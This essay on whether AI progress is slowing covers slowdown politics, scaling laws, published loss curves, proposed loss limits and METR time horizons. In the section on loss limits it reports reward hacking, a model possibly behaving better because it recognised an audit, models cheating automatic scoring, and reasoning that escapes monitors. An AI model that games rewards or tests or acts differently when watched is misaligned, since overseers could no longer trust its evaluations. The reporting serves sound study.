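AI has created new problems for governments faster than they have passed laws to address them, which is known as the pacing problem. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing the technology down so that regulation could catch up. Companies rarely ask for that, and one might expect a slowdown to follow easily because these companies set the pace.

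No AI company gains by slowing down alone, because it would lose customers and investors while its rivals reached dangerous capabilities anyway. President Trump objected to a slowdown on similar grounds, with China as the rival. The strength of that objection depends on how far behind China is and whether it would slow down too. Many American voters have told pollsters that they would accept some risk to their country's lead, but their willingness doesn't determine whether China would agree.

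An agreement among the companies would solve the problem between them, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers, and a joint pause in AI development could look like one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

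On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against talks about a slowdown, though its filing doesn't show that the law forbids them. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than a new statute, though it would bind private plaintiffs less.

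Congress could order a slowdown, or set safety rules for every AI company, without the companies' agreement. By October, its main AI safety bill had not become law. That month, Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

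These arguments are about power as much as speed. Lawmakers have had four years since ChatGPT came out, and they don't need to know what next year's models can do to decide whether a federal law should override a state one. They can also write rules that stay current longer than the ozone penalties did. A test such as "imminent catastrophic risk" isn't tied to a particular capability, so it could last much longer, whatever its other faults.

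A slowdown would give Congress more time, but that would help only if the parties to the dispute used it to settle some of their disagreements. They would also have to agree on what to slow and how to measure it. One proposal uses pre-training loss as the measure.

The cases fit the prediction, from the theories of lag, that delay grows with the number of people who must consent. One administrator could close decomp.dev, and 25 mathematicians could agree on a text in about a week, while Congress needs majorities in two chambers and usually the president's signature. But the smaller groups also had far easier tasks than writing a law that thousands of companies must obey, and neither the closure nor the declaration has yet made AI easier to live with.

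### Fields that adapted, and fields nobody wrote about

Journalists write about websites that close but seldom about those that add a rule on AI and keep running, so headlines don't show what share of fields have struggled. They would look much as they do now whether four fields had struggled out of 20 that AI reached this year or four out of 200.

In computer security, if standard good practice stops nearly all the attacks that the NCSC has seen, then organisations that followed it coped and are missing from the breach statistics because they had few break-ins to report. The Linux developers also kept up with their part of the work. More than a thousand patches in a month is a sign of strain, but also a sign that repairs are getting done.

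Specialists in Lean told Quanta that they expected to know within hours whether Alpöge's proof was valid, even though it runs to 17 million lines of code. The check could be this quick because mathematicians and programmers had spent years building the language and a library of proofs in it, before anyone needed them for a flood of AI results. This is some evidence that people can adjust to a technology before it arrives. However, Lean can only confirm that a proof is valid, and people still have to work to understand it.

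The board game Go is the clearest case of a field that recovered. Its professionals were shocked in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players. Programs have stayed ahead of people since then, but djbinder observes that professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people. djbinder thinks mathematics is different because a theorem stays proved, so mathematicians can't compete to prove it again without the machine. Go suggests that people can adjust to AI that far exceeds them if they still value the human activity for itself. The example is less relevant to jobs where customers only want the result.

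People who don't complain publicly may still be struggling. Mathematicians write well, have secure platforms and run a blog, Proofs and Prompts, where dozens of them described their reactions within two days of OpenAI's release. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported their grief and anger to a wide audience. A translator who loses work one contract at a time has no such audience, and neither does a school secretary who spends evenings sorting AI-written complaints. The published cases therefore leave out some people who adjusted quietly and others whose struggles no reporter has covered.

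## Whether returns to larger models are diminishing

Larger models bring less and less improvement for the money, and AI developers knew this before ChatGPT existed. This is the usual reason for expecting AI to slow down by itself, which would give some relief to many of the people under strain, from mathematicians to security staff. Models have kept improving despite the falling returns, so the disagreement is about how long growing budgets can make up for them.

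### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pre-training loss from the resources that go into its training. A simple version uses only computing power:

L = E + A · C^(−a)

- L is the pre-training loss.
- C is the amount of computing in the training run. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end.
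- A sets the size of everything above that floor, the "reducible" part of the loss. It depends on the data, the model's design and the units of C.
- a sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks as C grows.

Researchers estimate these constants by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that the relation is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude when plotted on logarithmic axes. A company can therefore predict the loss of a large model from runs that use a fraction of the compute. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues estimated the exponent a at about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using a version of the formula without E.

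With a = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11%. If the first increase raises the bill from $10 million to $100 million, the second raises it to $1 billion. Under this formula, each additional dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before, at every level of spending. Halving the reducible part would take about a million times the computing power.

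The exponent depends on how models are trained and how the curve is fitted. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) increased the data along with the size of the model, and also estimated the floor on the loss. Its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the computing power cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 30%. That is a much better return, but each further cut still takes more computing power than the last.

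"Scaling has stopped working" is a stronger claim than "returns are diminishing". The first would mean that the largest models have a higher loss than the curve fitted to smaller models predicts. People often cite evidence for the weaker claim as if it proved the stronger one.

### Steady progress from growing inputs

The same formula gives steady progress over time if computing power grows exponentially. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing power each year, roughly the growth Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024, the reducible loss falls by 6.7% a year. For as long as that growth continues, a graph of the reducible loss over time shows no sign of diminishing returns.

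If developers instead add the same amount of computing power each year, the reducible loss falls by 3.4% between the first year and the second, but by only 0.5% between the tenth and the eleventh. If they stop adding computing power, only better data or methods can lower the loss further.

Returns can diminish without progress slowing, as happened with computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

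Chip research grew 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year, which a growing economy can sustain for a long time. Computing power for training that quadruples every year grows a thousandfold in five years, and it can't keep that up for nearly as long as chip research kept growing. In this respect the comparison is too favorable to AI.

Better methods can fill part of the gap, because halving the computing power a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found in 2024 that methods had improved faster than hardware did under Moore's law, but that increased computing power had contributed more to performance. This balance seems to have changed since.

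### Why small gains can matter greatly

Customers don't pay for a lower loss (the measure of a model's error in predicting text), but a small drop in it can change the model's behaviour more than the size of the drop would imply. The team behind GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, held this view, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. They reasoned that a model predicts text better by capturing more of the structure behind it, which also helps with other tasks.

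Long tasks offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a task has H steps, a model does each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A single-step benchmark would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which looks like diminishing returns, even though the model can now do tasks ten times as long.

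In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge to test whether returns to larger models are diminishing. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn a model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even small models did a single turn almost perfectly, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. When reasoning models did as many steps as they could in one turn, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, managed 432.

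The experiments also revealed a flaw in the calculation, which assumes that errors are independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes the more errors the record contained. Making the model larger didn't fix this, but training it to reason before answering largely did.

Errors can also depend on each other in ways that help, as when an agent tests its own code and repairs a mistake before it ruins the task. Some failures have little to do with length. A model that can't read a certain kind of chart will fail a three-step task that includes one, but may complete a thousand-step task that doesn't. The formula explains how small gains can have large effects, but it is a poor predictor of how long a task a particular model can complete.

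It also does not cancel the scaling law. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the computing power would cut them by 11% and lengthen the tasks AI can complete by only about 12%. Those tasks have lengthened far faster than that, so error rates on them must have fallen much more steeply than the average loss. This is possible because the loss covers all kinds of text, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the steps that decide whether a task succeeds.

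### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news organisations reported within a few days that AI companies were disappointed with their larger models. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had performed less well than Google had hoped and that Anthropic's largest model was late. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

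The idea had reached policy research by January 2025. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that pre-training "may be hitting a wall" and warned that governments were writing laws that assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs.

Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor were more cautious in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). They thought it was too early to conclude that scaling had stopped working, and noted that industry opinion had changed quickly without much new public evidence. Company insiders had been confident that scaling would continue, and the three saw little reason to trust the insiders' new view more than their old one. They expected gains from letting models reason for longer, mainly in fields such as mathematics and coding where answers are easy to check.

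That forecast held up well. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 the same month, with large gains in mathematics and coding. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which was better than the older GPT-4o but behind the reasoning models on many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of a faster trend to April 2024, so progress had been speeding up while people said it had hit a wall. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes the same irony.

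But the press reports were partly right. Reporters had noticed a real stall in pre-training, which many readers mistook for a stall in AI as a whole. OpenAI published its pre-training losses two years after the reports, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the stages after pre-training.

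Claims of diminishing returns resurfaced in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Altman had compared talking to it with talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only modestly better than the models they already had. A fault on launch day sent some questions to a weaker version, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

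GPT-5's reception was poor evidence that larger models had stopped bringing gains, because the model took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, well above o3's. Within about six months, METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours, although its test was close to saturation by then.

### Limits of data, power and money

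In November 2026, the AI100 panel made the most recent authoritative case that returns to larger models are diminishing. The panel wrote that developers were running short of fresh, high-quality data and that the computing power for frontier models had become too expensive. Constantin reports that the panel thinks the next phase will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

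The shortage of data arises because larger models need more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch this supply by training on the same text several times or by having models write new text. The second method works well for mathematics and code because a computer can discard the wrong answers, but nobody has such a filter for history or fiction.

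Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how far power and chip supplies will allow training to grow. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production likely to be the tightest constraints. With the exponent of 0.05, a 10,000-fold increase would cut the reducible loss by 37%, so there is room for progress, but each gain requires a lot of construction. That construction also needs public consent, and in the November elections American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin.

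Financial limits are less fixed than physical ones because they depend on what investors expect to earn. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Spending can keep growing that fast only while investors think the next model will earn back its cost. Diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in money, because a small drop in loss might be worth far more than it cost if it lets a model do a job that no earlier model could. The panel's finding that AI "is not yet paying its way" is a stronger reason to expect a pause in spending than the shape of the scaling law.

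Anthropic co-founder McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and costing $2 an hour each. This complicates the argument about cost, because $140 million is a small sum for an industry that spends many billions.

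The panel was therefore probably right that better algorithms would account for more of the progress, but what it called the next phase may already have begun. Computing power still matters, and Anthropic still regards it as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. An estimate of the computing power used in one training run leaves out the failed experiments that made the run efficient.

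### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI published a chart of its pre-training losses since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.

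Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is calculated. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in text the model has not seen, researchers look up the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and it can be converted back into a typical probability. On test text from OpenAI's own program code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct token a 37% chance. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 (40%), and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761 (47%).

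Much progress came with the seemingly small gain of seven points since GPT-4. According to Pachocki, as summarised in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) on the German AI news site KIberblick, models with losses below 0.8 brought large advances in computer security and mathematics. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, he says, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single thread of staff messages.

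Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's pre-training has not plateaued. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured loss might explain the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, doubts that this explains the acceleration.

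gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved its problems in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sudden drop would reflect OpenAI catching up rather than a new era of progress.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November its best released model was at 0.237, a fall of about 0.022 a year, and its best internal model was at 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data and units, so we can compare how much each company sped up but not their losses directly. Anthropic's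 pre-training sped up by a factor of about two if we count the internal model and hardly at all if we don't. A sevenfold acceleration therefore seems to reflect OpenAI's progress more than progress in AI generally.

Neither curve shows whether returns are diminishing. To tell, we would need OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see. We would also need to know the floor E. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 with GPT-4o to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which cut the reducible part by 16% if the floor is zero but by 47% if it is 0.6.

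### Same loss, different capability

Pre-training loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Anthropic scored both companies' models on its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Company | Pre-training loss (company's own units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
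| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Best internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss because OpenAI measures it at the end of pre-training, when the two models were about equally good at predicting text. Large-scale reinforcement learning then taught o3 to work through a problem before answering, which raised its score to 22 points above GPT-4o's. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), citing Pachocki's post, notes that such reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

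GPT-4.5's larger pre-training run improved the model, which predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. But OpenAI got more from reinforcement learning at the time. When a company shifts its spending to whichever method yields the largest gains, the method it leaves behind will seem to have stopped producing gains even if it still works.

A fall in loss also doesn't always bring faster gains in measured capability. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in capability scores to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. The gain may show up in the scores later, or a given reduction in loss may produce less capability than it used to. The second would be a form of diminishing returns that the scaling law doesn't describe.

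### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures because he wants companies to slow down together, which requires some way to tell how fast they are going. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, describes the alarm at the time. METR had just estimated that research at Anthropic was going twice as fast as before, and many researchers had taken the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI might soon improve its own design.

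He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to train models below a given loss until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as judged by a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit. Loss is a practical measure for this because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when a model is less likely to be dangerous.

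Pachocki also thinks falling loss gives warning of new abilities. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. But the warning is vague. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

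Cotra's personal reaction to the proposal was that perplexity is a natural measure to track and set limits on. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game it. For example, they said a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit.

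Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover scaling laws, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. He also worries that companies could game a loss limit. Customers don't care about pre-training loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by letting it get worse, for example by changing the last phase of pre-training, and making up the difference later. To appear less capable on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

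Kaplan's most important objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of automated training tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. As evidence, he compared four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In an automated audit for misbehaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit.

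One serious argument for OpenAI's position is that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, and written reasoning is one of the main things people monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks the monitoring models will improve too. His case depends on their improving as fast as the models they monitor, and it is unclear whether they will.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they are also harder to agree on because companies would have to decide how much weight to give each.

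Both companies' approaches address a weakness in existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training computing power to identify the models that need the strictest oversight. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June for such rules to use 10^25 instead. The 10^26 threshold was based on the idea that a more capable model needs a bigger training run, but Kaplan now thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold.

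The same improvement in methods is a problem for a limit on loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could spend the pause looking for better ways to train. When the limit rose, they could reach the next one sooner and with fewer chips.

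## What the main measures of AI capability show

Pre-training loss misses much of what later training adds, so judging whether AI is slowing requires tests of finished models. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which both cover several years, show no sign of a slowdown, but gains have shrunk in votes by chatbot users.

### Why one benchmark can't show a long trend

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%. According to the AI Index, AI agents gained 54 percentage points on OSWorld in 2025 and have only 34 left to gain, so any further gain must be smaller, however fast AI improves. Gains on Humanity's Last Exam will also have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

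Scores are just as uninformative at the bottom. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They describe the relation between capability and score with an S-shaped formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

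- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%.
- α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point.

Suppose α is 1 and AI capability grows by one unit a year, starting two units below the benchmark's difficulty. The yearly scores are then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain rises from 15 points to 23, stays at 23 for another year, then shrinks to 15, 7 and 3. Capability grows at the same speed throughout, but a graph of the scores looks like an acceleration followed by a plateau.

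METR measures tasks by the hours of human work they take, so its scale has no maximum. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests still measure progress once models score near the maximum on easier ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method, which starts with a collection of tasks, originally 170 and mostly from software work. In one task, the model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In another, which takes a person eight hours, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each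 do one.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For the original study, professionals in software, machine learning and computer security made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

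AI models get the same tasks, along with software that lets them run commands and see the results. Each model now attempts every task six times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Staff also look for cheating, where a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the task asked.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
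- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

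The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

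The people METR times are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a 27-hour task on METR's scale might take someone already familiar with the work about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

### From one hour to 27

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more tasks, raised that estimate to 60 minutes.

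The table uses the revised figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra discussed, and the highest figure for a public model in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
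| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Best public model, new and harder tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | – |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. It also reports that models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This can be true even if their horizon is 27 hours, because a model sometimes completes tasks longer than its horizon. With the same slope as before, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task about 42% of the time.

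The last two rows of the table are not directly comparable, because METR changed the tasks between them. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, or one doubling every eight months. That looks like a sharp slowdown from the period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled about every three months. Working back from 27 hours at METR's own rate of one doubling every 3.6 months gives about five hours for the best model in February, just below the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Either the old test overstated that model's horizon, or the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests.

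In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is much closer to her first forecast, but it doesn't prove her second wrong, because she was predicting results on tasks like the old ones.

### How far to trust the time horizons

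Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, only 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, there is little data to show at what task length the model's success rate falls, so the interval around its estimate extends to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

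Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design. Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, so the 27-hour figure depends a good deal on how accurately METR can estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed.

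Errors of this kind matter less for the trend, which is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling times much steadier than the horizons. If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change.

One source of error is that METR estimates a task's length by averaging only successful attempts, which leaves out the time of people who gave up after a long struggle. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would be underestimating how long the longest tasks take a typical expert, and so underestimating the newest models most. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one.

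The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose 55% for GPT-5 and fell 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues had earlier applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days.

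Small differences between METR's published rates therefore mean little. For models since 2024, the January set gave a doubling time of 89 days, and the November figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Another change of tasks could produce most of that apparent slowdown. If the pace were back to the old seven months, METR's current doubling time would be wrong by a factor of nearly two, and none of these checks has found an error that large.

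Doubling the time a task takes a human may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

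Part of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came easily because it crossed that flat stretch. Growth since then has been at least as fast, even though each doubling is now a real increase in difficulty. On Fithian's reading, recent progress would be more impressive than the straight line on METR's graph suggests.

The trend is a less certain guide to other kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting screenshots of the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, although the test covers software engineering. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. Naam notes that tests a computer can score tend to favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Kwa and colleagues tried to check whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the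 situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks, but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is only modest reassurance, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The ECI applies the S-shaped formula to many benchmarks at once. Take an easy benchmark and a hard one, with α equal to 1 for both, and three models:

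- The oldest model scores 50% on the easy benchmark. Its capability therefore equals that benchmark's difficulty, which can serve as zero on the scale.
- A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts it at 3. It scores 12% on the hard one, so it is two units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 5.
- The latest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, one unit above its difficulty, so its capability is 6.

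The latest model is six units ahead of the oldest. The two never took the same test, but they can be compared because a model released between them took both tests.

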